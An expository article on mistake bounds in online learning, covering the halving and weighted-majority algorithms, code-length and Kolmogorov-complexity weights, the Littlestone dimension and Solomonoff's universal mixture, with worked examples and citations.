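# Mistake Bounds for Predicting Adversarially Chosen Sequences with Complexity-Weighted Hypotheses

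## The prediction game and what a mistake bound promises

Online learning is the branch of learning theory that studies prediction one item at a time. The learner answers a question, sees the correct answer, and moves on to the next. A mistake bound is an upper limit on the total number of wrong predictions. It holds for every sequence of questions, including one that an opponent picks to cause as many errors as possible.

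The central result of the subject is that this bound is lower when the rule that produces the answers is simpler. A learner can start with a huge set of candidate rules, give the simpler ones more weight, and let them all vote. The number of mistakes it makes is then at most about the length, in bits, of the rule that produces the answers, however many questions there are. This result combines two lines of research. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to predict by weighting computer programs according to their length, and Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, judged learners by the number of mistakes they make while learning.

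### The protocol

The game runs in rounds t = 1, 2, …, T. In each round:

1. the adversary presents an input xₜ;
2. the learner predicts a label ŷₜ, which in most of the theory is 0 or 1;
3. the adversary reveals the true label yₜ.

E is the number of rounds in which ŷₜ differs from yₜ. Geneson, Li and Tang (2025), in *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps*, give the example of forecasting the weather at a place with no historical records. The input is the past day's atmospheric conditions, the label is whether any rain or snow falls today, and the forecaster knows the right answer by evening. There is no training period, so mistakes count from the first guess, and learning continues for as long as examples arrive.

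A hypothesis h is a candidate rule that gives a label, or probabilities of labels, for each input and history. A learner has mistake bound M for a class of hypotheses if E never exceeds M, no matter which hypothesis in the class is the true rule or which inputs the adversary picks. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) defines a mistake bound this way.

The worst-case number of mistakes can depend on what the learner is told in step 3. Geneson and colleagues also describe a game with weaker feedback, in which the learner finds out only whether its guess was right. With two labels this changes nothing, because a wrong guess shows that the other label is correct. With k labels, the worst-case number of mistakes can grow by a factor of up to roughly k ln k.

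### Why a guarantee from samples lapses when inputs shift

Most guarantees in machine learning take a different form. The standard one comes from "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 and Servedio (2025) surveys in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. The learner receives a batch of labelled examples, each drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution D over inputs, then outputs one final hypothesis. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this hypothesis disagrees with the true rule on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from the same D.

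The theorem holds for any distribution D, but its guarantee covers only inputs drawn from D. It limits the share of D that falls on inputs where the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose that share is 1 per cent. If conditions change and every new input comes from that 1 per cent, the hypothesis is wrong every time. The theorem is still true of D, but D no longer produces the inputs. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned on the savannah which plants are good to eat and then finds itself in a rain forest. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) notes that such a mismatch usually degrades performance, though in some cases it helps certain fixed learning methods.

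The online game has no D for the inputs to shift away from. If the savannah turns into a rain forest halfway through, the bound on E still holds. In exchange for this robustness, the learner needs the true label in every round, indefinitely, and never has a finished rule that anyone has certified for unsupervised use.

### Three opponents

The word "adversary" covers settings that differ a great deal in difficulty.

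The weakest adversary chooses only the inputs, while some rule h in the learner's class sets every label. This setting is called realizable, meaning that one hypothesis in the class produces the labels exactly (or, where hypotheses give probabilities, with the true probabilities). Some authors let the adversary postpone the choice of rule. In *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020), the adversary chooses each label during the game, provided that some hypothesis in the class still fits all the labels so far. This extra freedom doesn't help the adversary over a finite run against a deterministic learner, because any rule that fits at the end could have been the true rule from the start.

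If the adversary also picks the labels and doesn't have to follow any rule, the learner cannot guarantee a low E. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, recall Thomas Cover's 1965 observation that the adversary can wait for each prediction and then announce the opposite label, so that the learner errs in all T rounds. Any useful guarantee in this setting therefore has to bound the learner's mistakes relative to those of the best hypothesis in its class.

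The remaining case is a random source with no opponent. A probability distribution generates the sequence, and the learner tries to match its probabilities. Here too, a plain count of mistakes can be the wrong measure. If the source is a fair coin, a learner who knows everything about it still errs half the time. Results for random sources therefore bound the gap between the learner's probabilities and the true ones, usually on average over the source's randomness. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states Solomonoff's version, in which the expected sum of squared gaps is at most about 0.35k plus a constant, where k is the length in bits of a program for the source. That program has to describe the inputs as well as the labels, so assuming it is short is much more demanding than assuming a short labelling rule.

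The usual score for a probabilistic prediction is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. The loss is 1 bit if the true label had probability 1/2, 3 bits if it had probability 1/8, and infinite if it had probability 0. Because the probabilities of successive labels multiply, their log losses add, and the total over a run is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the entire sequence. If the learner always predicts the label to which it assigns the higher probability, then whenever it errs, the true label had a probability of at most 1/2 and the loss for that round was at least 1 bit. Total log loss in bits is therefore at least E, the number of mistakes.

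### An adaptive adversary gains nothing

Against a deterministic learner, an adversary who adapts each input to the learner's past predictions can force no more mistakes than one who fixes all the inputs in advance. A deterministic learner's prediction is a function of the history and the current input, so anyone who knows that function can simulate the game between the adaptive adversary and a copy of the learner, and record the resulting inputs and labels. If the adversary presents this recorded sequence in the real game, the learner sees the same history at every step and therefore makes the same predictions and the same mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) make this point in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, where they observe that an adaptive adversary facing a deterministic learner learns nothing new during the game.

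So for a deterministic learner, a proof that covers every fixed sequence also covers every adaptive adversary. Randomized learners need more care because an adaptive adversary, unlike a fixed sequence, can react to their earlier coin tosses. Even then, an adversary can still use simulation to construct a useful fixed sequence. In *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026), the adversary first simulates the game against a deterministic forecaster that predicts the average of what the randomized forecaster would predict. It then reveals the resulting outcomes regardless of what the real forecaster does.

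One limit of the argument is that E counts only errors on the inputs that actually came up. If a poor prediction leads to harder inputs, E includes the errors on those inputs but not the prediction's role in bringing them about.

### Why some restriction or weighting is necessary

Suppose the learner knows only that a fixed rule sets the labels. The rule could be a lookup table that lists a label for each input, with no pattern. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give an example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, using functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same 19 numbers. The learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, that fit these observations, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the 19 possible values, even though most people would guess that 0 goes to 0. The same holds for every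 other unseen input. If all tables have equal weight, the observations therefore give no information about the labels of unseen inputs.

In the prediction game, allowing every lookup table lets the adversary make the learner wrong on every input. With n possible inputs and two labels, the adversary shows each input once and reveals the label that the learner did not predict. The answers fit one of the 2ⁿ tables, so the game is realizable throughout, yet the learner makes n mistakes. With infinitely many inputs, the number of mistakes is unbounded. As long as no input repeats, requiring the adversary's labels to fit some lookup table does not restrict it, so it is exactly as strong as Cover's adversary, which can choose any labels.

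Much simpler classes can also lack a finite mistake bound. Consider rules of the form "label 1 if x is at least θ", where x and θ lie between 0 and 1. In each round, the adversary asks about the midpoint of the interval in which θ may still lie and contradicts the learner's prediction, which halves the interval. After every round, some θ fits all the labels so far, even though the learner has erred each time.

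One way to guarantee a finite mistake bound is to restrict the class of rules to one with a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner for the class. It equals the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of inputs in which every path of yes-or-no answers fits some rule in the class. Plaut and colleagues mention that the threshold rules have infinite Littlestone dimension.

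The other way out, and the most important one here, is to keep all the rules but give them unequal prior weights. The prior weight w(h) is the share of belief that h gets before any data, and the weights sum to at most 1. Each rule then has its own ceiling, which is low for rules with much weight and high for rules with little. A threshold at θ = 3/8 takes only a few bits to write down, so the adversary cannot keep up the midpoint trick for long if that is the true threshold. To keep it up for 1,000 rounds, the adversary needs a θ with about 1,000 binary digits and no shorter description. Patternless tables get so little weight that their ceilings are useless, as they should be. The weights must come from somewhere other than the data. Ebtekar and colleagues show that past problems cannot supply them unaided, because learning which weights work is itself a learning problem, and the same count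 applies to it.

### Weights from code lengths

Description length is a natural source of weights, but the descriptions must come from a self-delimiting code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where each one stops. Ebtekar and colleagues mention a very simple example for the positive integers. The codeword for n is its binary form with zeros added in front, one fewer than the number of binary digits in n.

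| Number | Codeword | Length in bits | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 010 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 011 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 00100 | 5 | 1/32 |
| 5 | 00101 | 5 | 1/32 |

The string 010001011 can be read in only one way. It starts with one zero, so the first number has two digits, 10, which is 2. Two zeros follow, so the next number has three digits, 101, which is 5. The remaining digit is the number 1.

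The weight in the right-hand column is 2 to the power of minus the length. The one codeword of length 1 contributes 1/2 to the total, the two of length 3 contribute 1/4, the four of length 5 contribute 1/8, and the series adds up to exactly 1. The Kraft inequality states that for any self-delimiting code, the sum of these weights is at most 1. To see why, suppose a fair coin is tossed repeatedly and the results are recorded as bits. The probability that the record starts with a particular codeword of k bits is 2⁻ᵏ. The record can't start with two different codewords, since one would then be the beginning of the other, which a self-delimiting code doesn't allow. The events are therefore mutually exclusive, and their probabilities sum to at most 1. Without the self-delimiting property, the sum can exceed 1. If every bit string were a codeword, the two strings of length 1 would contribute 1,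 the four of length 2 would contribute another 1, and so on for every length, making the sum infinite.

If we number the hypotheses and give each one the weight of its codeword, hypothesis 5 has a 5-bit codeword and weight 1/32. If it is the true rule, a weighted vote makes at most 5 mistakes. Conversely, any set of weights yields a self-delimiting code in which h takes log₂(1/w(h)) bits, rounded up. "Simple" therefore means only "short in the chosen code", and someone who prefers strange rules can write a code that makes them short.

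### Complexity and its constant

Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to make the choice of code less arbitrary by using a programming language as the code. K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that computes h on a fixed reference machine that can run any program. Because these programs are self-delimiting, they satisfy the Kraft inequality, so the weights 2^(-K(h)) sum to at most 1.

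Changing the reference machine changes the values of K, but only within limits. Suppose a c-bit interpreter lets machine A run programs written for machine B. Putting the interpreter in front of any program for B gives a program for A, so a hypothesis's complexity on A is at most its complexity on B plus c, where c is the same for every hypothesis. This is the invariance theorem, which people often cite to argue that the choice of machine does not matter.

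Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, objects that the constant matters. For two fixed machines, the complexities per symbol converge as a sequence grows. But if the sequence is fixed first and the machines are chosen afterwards, the complexities can differ by any amount. The second case is often the relevant one for a mistake bound, because the bound limits the errors made in finding one true rule. If the interpreter takes 2,000 bits, a rule of 50 bits on one machine may have a complexity of 2,050 on the other. Neither bound depends on T, but one allows 50 mistakes and the other 2,050. Ebtekar and colleagues would shrink the constant by letting the machine consult all the information already at hand, so that a program need only point to an existing interpreter or data set. This helps with rules the builders of a learner could easily have written, but it also means accepting that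 simplicity depends on what information one already has.

### What lies outside the bound

A ceiling of 20 mistakes in a million rounds means an average error rate of at most 0.002 per cent, but it does not give the chance of an error in the next round, because the mistakes can fall anywhere. Wu and colleagues use a class in which one rule labels every input 0 and each of the others does the same with a single exception. A rule whose exception is the millionth input agrees with the all-zero rule for the first 999,999 rounds. Adding such a late exception barely raises the rule's ceiling, since the number one million takes only 39 bits in the small code above. The mistake-bound model also does not require the learner to warn of a possible mistake. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a stricter model, "Knows What It Knows", in which the learner must recognise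 every input on which it might err and decline to answer.

The bound also doesn't account for how much harm each mistake does. A spam filter that misfiles a newsletter adds 1 to E, and so does a surgical robot that cuts an artery. Plaut and colleagues observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake is too harmful. A bound of 20 mistakes offers little reassurance when even one could be irreparable.

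The mistake bound also depends on step 3 of the protocol, where the learner receives the true label. Suppose the labels stop arriving after round 500, while the learner still predicts the wrong label for some input. The learner can no longer correct this error, so the adversary can present that input in every round from 501 on, and E rises by one each time.

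## Weighted voting and the basic bound

### The halving algorithm

Suppose the learner has a list of N rules, one of which sets every label. It could follow any rule that fits the labels so far and switch to another after each mistake. Each mistake eliminates at least the rule the learner was following, so it makes at most N − 1 mistakes. It can reach this bound in the class from Wu and colleagues, which contains the all-zero rule and rules that each differ from it on a single input. If the all-zero rule is the true one, the learner may follow, in each round, the rule whose exception is the current input. With 1,024 rules, it would then make 1,023 mistakes.

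The halving algorithm does much better by predicting the label that most of the remaining rules give. It then deletes the rules that gave the wrong label. Each mistake therefore removes at least half of the remaining rules. The true rule always remains, so the algorithm makes at most log₂N mistakes with N rules, or 10 with 1,024 rules. Littlestone named the algorithm but traced the idea to Barzdin and Freivalds (1972), Mitchell (1982) and Angluin (1987). The bound also holds if the algorithm updates its list only after mistakes.

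The algorithm fails on an infinite list of rules, because half of an infinite list is still infinite. Even on a finite list, every rule has the same mistake bound, however simple or bizarre it is.

### From counting rules to weighing them

Both problems go away if the learner adds up prior weights instead of counting rules. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, study a family of such votes, some of which only reduce the weight of a rule that errs, for use when no rule is perfect. When one rule is exactly right, the learner can delete the others outright. In each round, it:

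1. adds up the weights of the surviving hypotheses that label the input 0, and separately of those that label it 1;
2. predicts the label with the larger total, or either label if they tie;
3. sees the true label and deletes every hypothesis that gave the other one.

The proof tracks the total weight W of the surviving hypotheses, which is at most 1 at the start. When the learner errs, it deletes every hypothesis that gave the predicted label. Those hypotheses held at least half of W, so each mistake at least halves W. W never increases in the other rounds, so after E mistakes it is at most 2⁻ᴱ.

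The true hypothesis h gives the right label every time, so the learner never deletes it, and W always includes w(h). Putting the two facts together gives

w(h) ≤ W ≤ 2⁻ᴱ, and hence E ≤ log₂(1/w(h)).

If each hypothesis h has weight 2^(-K(h)), the right-hand side is K(h) for the true rule h, so the learner makes at most as many mistakes as there are bits in the rule's shortest description.

The proof holds however the adversary picks the inputs, and the bound does not depend on the number of rounds T. The learner doesn't need to know h, so the same vote satisfies the bound for every hypothesis at once. The proof also works for an infinite list of hypotheses, because their weights still have a finite sum.

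The mistake bound is lower if several hypotheses correctly label every input that appears. The learner deletes none of them, so their combined weight can replace w(h) in the bound. Littlestone and Warmuth give the case of n equally weighted hypotheses, k of which never err, where the bound is log₂(n/k).

In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter (2003) uses log loss to derive the same bound for any number of labels. The mixture ξ gives each label a probability equal to its share of the surviving weight. As before, a learner that predicts the most probable label loses at least 1 bit per mistake, so E is at most the total log loss. Since ξ gives the whole sequence of labels a probability of at least w(h), that total is at most log₂(1/w(h)) bits.

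### A run with eight rules

In this example, the inputs are positive integers, and the true rule gives a number the label 1 if it is prime. The learner starts with eight rules, whose weights add up to 1. The table shows each rule's label for the four numbers the adversary asks about. A dash means the learner has already deleted the rule.

| Label 1 if the number is… | Weight | 9 | 15 | 2 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
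| anything (always 1) | 4/16 | 1 | – | – | – |
| nothing (always 0) | 4/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| even | 2/16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| odd | 2/16 | 1 | – | – | – |
| a multiple of 3 | 1/16 | 1 | – | – | – |
| greater than 10 | 1/16 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| prime | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a perfect square | 1/16 | 1 | – | – | – |
| **Weight for 0** | | 8/16 | 7/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| **Weight for 1** | | 8/16 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 2/16 |
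| **Prediction** | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **True label** | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At 9 the vote is tied, and the learner wrongly predicts 1. This mistake eliminates half the weight. At 15 the learner is right, and the answer still eliminates "greater than 10". At 2 the always-0 rule outweighs the other two remaining rules, which are both right, so the learner makes its second mistake. At 8 "even" outweighs "prime", and the learner makes its third. Only the true rule, "prime", is left, so the learner makes no more mistakes. It makes 3 in total, within the bound of log₂16 = 4.

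With equal weights and the same way of breaking ties, the learner would have made 2 mistakes on these questions, one fewer than with unequal weights, because "even" and "prime" would have outvoted the always-0 rule at the number 2. Equal weights give every rule a ceiling of 3. Unequal weights, which favor the simplest rules, lower the ceiling to 2 for the always-0 and always-1 rules, keep it at 3 for "even" and "odd", and raise it to 4 for the rest.

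### Ceilings as a budget

Hutter shows that no deterministic learner can improve on the bound in general. Take a class of 2ⁿ binary sequences, each starting with a different string of n bits. For any such learner, one sequence in the class contradicts its prediction at each of the first n positions, as with the lookup tables earlier, so the learner makes n mistakes on that sequence. If all the sequences have equal weight 2⁻ⁿ, the bound is also exactly n.

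Tossing a coin at each position would give n/2 mistakes on average. Littlestone and Warmuth mention a randomized voting rule, due to Vladimir Vovk, whose expected number of mistakes is at most half the deterministic bound. This guarantee holds only on average.

Littlestone and Warmuth also work out which mistake ceilings a designer can guarantee at the same time. To make at most Mᵢ mistakes whenever rule i is the true one, the designer can set starting weights in proportion to 2^(−Mᵢ), provided these powers add up to less than 2. (The limit is 2 instead of 1 because mistakes come in whole numbers, so a ceiling of 3.9 is as good as 3.) With eight rules, a ceiling of 3 for each is allowed because the sum is 1, but a ceiling of 2 for each is not, because the sum is exactly 2. Ceilings of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7 give a sum just under 2, and a learner can meet them by following the rules in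 order and moving to the next after each mistake.

The converse holds for a list of rules if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to the rules, some input makes them give exactly those labels. The ceilings of any deterministic learner must then satisfy the same inequality. In the proof, the adversary repeatedly chooses an input that splits the surviving weight roughly in half, then announces the label the learner did not predict. On such a list, fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ rules can have a ceiling of k or less, which limits how many rules a designer can treat as simple. The condition is demanding because n rules need at least 2ⁿ different inputs.

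For an infinite list, a simple choice is to give the i-th rule weight 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights sum to 1, and the ceiling is log₂(i(i + 1)), or 39 mistakes for the millionth rule. Barzdin and Freivalds's method has a ceiling of about log₂i + log₂log i, which is roughly 24 for the same rule, ignoring a smaller term. Ceilings of log₂i alone are impossible on a list with full variety, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. No learner can add up infinitely many weights, so Littlestone and Warmuth's version uses only a finite initial part of the list and extends it after mistakes, which raises the ceiling by at most 1.

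### Are code-length weights the best choice?

Hutter shows that, on a fixed series of inputs, a vote with any positive weights is Pareto optimal, which means that no other predictor does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under one. This is because the vote minimizes the weighted average of its mistakes over all hypotheses. A predictor that does better under one hypothesis must therefore do worse under another, and the weights limit how much it can gain in return. Suppose a predictor differs from the vote under only two hypotheses, with weights 1/4 and 1/1,024. One extra mistake under the heavier hypothesis could avoid up to 256 under the lighter one, but avoiding one mistake under the heavier hypothesis would take at least 256 extra mistakes under the lighter one. Since every set of positive weights gives a Pareto optimal vote, Pareto optimality gives no reason to prefer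 one set over another.

The case for 2^(-K(h)) compares it with rival weights v that a short program can compute, or at least approximate from below. Such a program supplies a self-delimiting code in which h takes about log₂(1/v(h)) bits. Writing the program for v first and the codeword for h after it gives a program for h. Therefore

K(h) ≤ log₂(1/v(h)) + K(v) + c,

where K(v) is the length of the program for v and c is a constant. The ceiling under 2^(-K(h)) thus exceeds the rival's by at most K(v) + c, whichever hypothesis is true. If an expert's weights take 300 bits to write down, a learner who has never met the expert gives up at most 300 + c mistakes in the ceiling.

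Hutter calls this "more of a bootstrap argument", because it assumes some of the simplicity it sets out to justify. It considers only alternative weights that have short programs. Weights that put 1/2 on the true rule would give a bound of 1, but a program for them has to describe that rule, so the argument excludes them when the rule is complex. Hutter adds that the choice of weights isn't unique, even up to a constant factor. Any positive weights over the full class of programs lead to the same mixture within a constant factor, but that factor may be unacceptably large. The argument therefore shows that code-length weights are a safe default, within a constant that nobody has shown to be small.

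### Where the bound is loose

The bound can be far above the best possible result, as it is for the class in which each rule labels exactly one input 1. Littlestone observes that the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake on any finite class of this kind. For an infinite class, a learner can predict 0 until it sees a label of 1, which identifies the true rule, so it also makes at most one mistake. Yet log₂(1/w(h)) is unbounded over the class, since infinitely many weights can't all stay above a fixed positive number. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) puts the points on the real line, which makes the class uncountable. At most countably many rules can have positive weight, so log₂(1/w(h)) is infinite for all the others, even though the same learner still makes at most one mistake.

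The weighted vote itself can do badly here, so the problem is not only in the arithmetic of the bound. Suppose infinitely many single-point rules have positive weight and no other rule does. The adversary picks a surviving rule, then asks about other points and labels them 0 until the other surviving rules together weigh less than the one it picked. This must happen eventually, because the weights have a finite sum. Next it asks about the picked rule's point. The vote favours 1, the adversary answers 0, and infinitely many rules remain, so the adversary can repeat this. For any number M, the vote therefore errs at least M times on some sequence labelled by a single-point rule.

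Adding a rule that labels everything 0 solves this. As long as every label is 0, that rule stays in the vote, so by the basic bound the vote can wrongly predict 1 at most log₂(1/w₀) times, where w₀ is the weight of the added rule. The first label of 1 causes at most one more mistake and identifies the true rule. If w₀ is 1/2, the learner makes at most 2 mistakes for any single-point rule with positive weight, however small. The number of mistakes therefore depends on the other rules in the class as well as on the true rule's weight.

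### The Littlestone dimension

The best possible mistake bound for a class is exactly its Littlestone dimension, the depth d of the deepest complete binary tree of inputs in which every path of answers fits some rule in the class. Littlestone calls such a tree a mistake tree. According to *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020), the name "Littlestone dimension" appears to come from a 2009 paper by Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz. The definition extends to more than two labels, as in *Verify to Amplify* (2026), if the two branches at each node carry different labels.

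For example, in Littlestone's threshold rules, x runs from 1 to 7, j runs from 1 to 8, and rule j labels x with 1 if x is less than j and 0 otherwise. The top of the tree is x = 4. If the label there is 0, then j is at most 4 and the next input is 2. If it is 1, then j is at least 5 and the next input is 6. The bottom row is 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each of the eight paths fits exactly one rule, so the depth is 3.

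An adversary starts at the top of the tree. In each round, it presents the current input, announces the label that the learner did not predict, and follows that branch to the next input. After d rounds the learner has made d mistakes, and some rule in the class still fits all the labels, so no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than d mistakes.

Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm guarantees exactly d. Like the halving algorithm, it keeps the rules that fit so far and splits them into those that label the current input 0 and those that label it 1. But instead of comparing the sizes of the two groups, it compares their Littlestone dimensions, and predicts the label of the group with the larger one. (An empty group has dimension −1.)

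Suppose the surviving rules have dimension d. The two groups can't both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the current input would make a tree of depth d + 1 for the survivors. So at least one group has dimension d − 1 or less. A mistake leaves the group with the smaller dimension, or one of two equal ones, so it lowers the dimension by at least 1. Once the dimension reaches 0, the learner makes no more mistakes, because all the surviving rules agree on every input. If two of them differed on some input, that input would form a tree of depth 1.

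Littlestone gives a class of nine rules on which the Standard Optimal Algorithm has a lower worst-case number of mistakes than the halving algorithm. Five of the rules label an input x as 0, and each of these labels exactly one other input as 1, a different input for each rule. The other four label x as 1 and give all four combinations of labels on two further inputs. The halving algorithm predicts 0 for x, following the majority. If that is wrong, it can make two more mistakes with the four remaining rules, for a total of 3. The Standard Optimal Algorithm predicts 1, because the four rules that label x as 1 could lead to more mistakes later. If that is wrong, it can make only one more mistake with the five remaining rules, so it never makes more than 2. A weighted vote also achieves 2 if each of the four rules has weight 1/5 and each of the five has weight 1/25, so the halving algorithm's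 extra mistake is partly due to its choice of weights.

For a finite class of N hypotheses, the Littlestone dimension is at most log₂N, because the halving algorithm makes at most that many mistakes. Single-point rules have dimension 1, however many there are. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) proves that a randomized version of the dimension equals the lowest expected number of mistakes that a randomized learner can guarantee.

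The thresholds also show how predicting an adversary's sequence differs from learning from random samples. The usual measure of difficulty for random samples is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the rules in the class produce every possible pattern of labels. Littlestone proves that the VC dimension never exceeds the optimal mistake bound, but it can be far lower. For thresholds it is 1, because a rule that assigns the label 1 to a number must also assign it to every smaller number. Yet an adversary can force n mistakes with a class of 2ⁿ thresholds. Random samples soon narrow the threshold to an interval in which few new samples fall, but an adversary can keep choosing inputs from that interval.

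The Standard Optimal Algorithm is mainly of theoretical use because the dimensions are hard to compute. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) shows that whether a class has a uniform mistake bound can even be undecidable.

### Uniform and non-uniform bounds

Thresholds at arbitrary real numbers between 0 and 1 have mistake trees of every depth, which is why the midpoint questions described earlier can keep forcing mistakes. If the adversary places its questions a little more carefully, a single real θ fits the whole infinite sequence of labels, so the learner errs forever even though the labels follow a true rule. Weights can't prevent this, because only countably many rules can have positive weight. The real numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable, so all but countably many thresholds have zero weight.

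If the class contains only thresholds at binary fractions, such as 3/8 or 11/16, there are still trees of every depth, so the Littlestone dimension is still infinite. For any M, an adversary can force M mistakes using labels that agree with some threshold in the class. But these thresholds can be listed, so each can have positive weight and therefore a finite mistake bound, even though no single bound holds for the whole class.

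A uniform bound is a single number that covers every rule in the class, and it exists exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. A non-uniform bound is finite for each rule but can be arbitrarily large across the class. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) proves that a learner with a non-uniform bound exists exactly when the class is a countable union of classes that each have finite Littlestone dimension. Every countable class qualifies, since each rule on its own is a class of dimension 0. The class of single-point rules on the real line is uncountable but also qualifies because it has dimension 1, while the class of thresholds at all real numbers does not qualify.

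In one direction of the proof, every rule has its own finite ceiling, and the rules with ceiling n form class n. Each class has a uniform bound and therefore finite dimension, and there are countably many classes. For the other direction, a learner can run one Standard Optimal Algorithm for each class and combine their predictions, for example with Littlestone and Warmuth's vote for infinite lists. If the true rule is in class i, which has dimension dᵢ, the learner makes at most a constant times (log i + dᵢ) mistakes. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* also shows that the same classes have a non-uniform bound whether the inputs are random or chosen by an adversary.

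These results assume that the adversary commits to a true rule. Postponing that choice doesn't help the adversary over a finite run, but it can over an infinite one, the case that *A Theory of Universal Learning* studies. For example, if the rules allow only binary fractions for θ, the adversary can give the answers that fit an irrational θ. Some binary fraction still fits after any finite number of rounds, but none fits the whole infinite sequence. No rule's mistake bound then applies, so the learner can keep making mistakes forever.

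In that setting, a learner can make only finitely many mistakes on every sequence exactly when the class has no infinite mistake tree. A class can have trees of every finite depth without having an infinite one. Suppose the inputs are divided into blocks, with n inputs in block n, and the class contains every rule that is 0 outside a single block. Block n provides a tree of depth n, so the dimension is infinite. But a learner can predict 0 until it sees a 1, which identifies the block. If it is block n, the learner can then make at most n − 1 more mistakes. No tree is infinite, because taking the branch for the label 1 always leaves finitely many rules.

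A uniform bound also lets us tell when a learner will make no more mistakes. If the Littlestone dimension is 10 and the Standard Optimal Algorithm has made 10 mistakes, it won't make another. We can't tell this from a non-uniform bound, because the bound depends on the true rule, which is unknown. After 10 mistakes on thresholds at binary fractions, we can conclude that the true threshold has weight at most 1/1,024, but infinitely many thresholds still fit the labels, and their mistake bounds have no upper limit.

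## Solomonoff's mixture over all programs

A weighted vote needs a list of hypotheses, and Solomonoff's idea was to include every program. In the basic version, the learner sees a sequence one bit at a time, with no separate inputs, and predicts each next bit. A hypothesis is either a program that prints a sequence or a source, which is a program that computes the probability of each next bit.

### A universal machine fed with coin tosses

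The reference machine reads its program from a one-way input tape and writes its output on a one-way output tape, so it can't erase a bit it has printed. M(x) is the probability that the output starts with the string x if the input bits are tosses of a fair coin. *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) also writes M(x) as a sum, with a term 2⁻ᵏ for every k-bit program that makes the machine print x and leaves no bits unread. M(x) is therefore the total weight of the programs still in the vote after the learner has seen x.

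Some programs print a few bits and then stop, or go on computing forever without printing anything more. If such a program prints exactly x, its weight counts towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so these two add up to less than M(x). A function for which this sum can be less than M(x) is called a semimeasure. In a true probability distribution, the two values always add up to exactly M(x). No algorithm can tell in general which programs will stall, so Leonid Levin, who made the theory rigorous around 1970, kept them in.

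The learner can rescale the weights so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 sum to one. Suppose that after some history, half of the remaining weight belongs to programs that print 0 next, three tenths to programs that print 1, and one fifth to programs that print nothing more. The mixture ξ excludes the last group and gives 0 a probability of 5/8 and 1 a probability of 3/8. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, cites a result of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits need not follow any computable rule. M can fail to learn the repetition without rescaling, but it succeeds with rescaling.

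Levin's version of the mixture averages over random sources as well as fixed sequences. It includes every semimeasure ν that a program can approximate from below, with weight 2^(-K(ν)). The result agrees with M up to a constant factor because a program can already use the remaining coin tosses on its input tape as random numbers.

### Dominance

The same fact gives the mixture its most important property. Let μ be a computable source with complexity K(μ). With probability at least 2^(-K(μ)-c), the coin tosses begin by spelling out a program for μ, together with c bits of instructions for drawing a sequence from it. The machine then uses the later tosses to draw the sequence, which starts with x with probability μ(x). Therefore, for every string x,

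M(x) ≥ 2^(-K(μ)-c) · μ(x).

This inequality, called dominance, also holds for ξ because rescaling never lowers a string's probability. If a 100-bit program prints a 1,000-bit sequence, the mixture gives that sequence a probability of at least 2^(-100-c), while a fair coin gives it 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Dominance requires no assumption about how x was generated, so on any sequence the total log loss of ξ exceeds that of a computable predictor by at most the predictor's complexity plus c. Sterkenburg calls this optimality and distinguishes it from reliability, which means converging to the right probabilities when the source is computable.

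### The telescoping proof

Suppose that a program of K bits prints the whole infinite sequence, and let pₜ be the probability that ξ gives to the bit that actually appears in round t. Each pₜ is the probability of the first t bits divided by that of the first t − 1. In the product of these ratios, every term except the last cancels, so the log losses add up, as before, to that of the whole string:

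log₂(1/p₁) + … + log₂(1/p_T) = log₂(1/ξ(x)) ≤ K + c,

where x is the first T bits. The right-hand side doesn't depend on T, so the total stays below K + c forever.

ξ gives the wrong bit probability 1 − pₜ, which is never more than the natural logarithm of 1/pₜ. The summed error probability is therefore at most K ln 2 plus a constant, or about 0.69K. This sum equals the expected number of mistakes for a learner that chooses each bit at random with the probabilities in ξ. A learner that always picks the likelier bit incurs at least 1 bit of log loss with each mistake, so it makes at most K + c mistakes.

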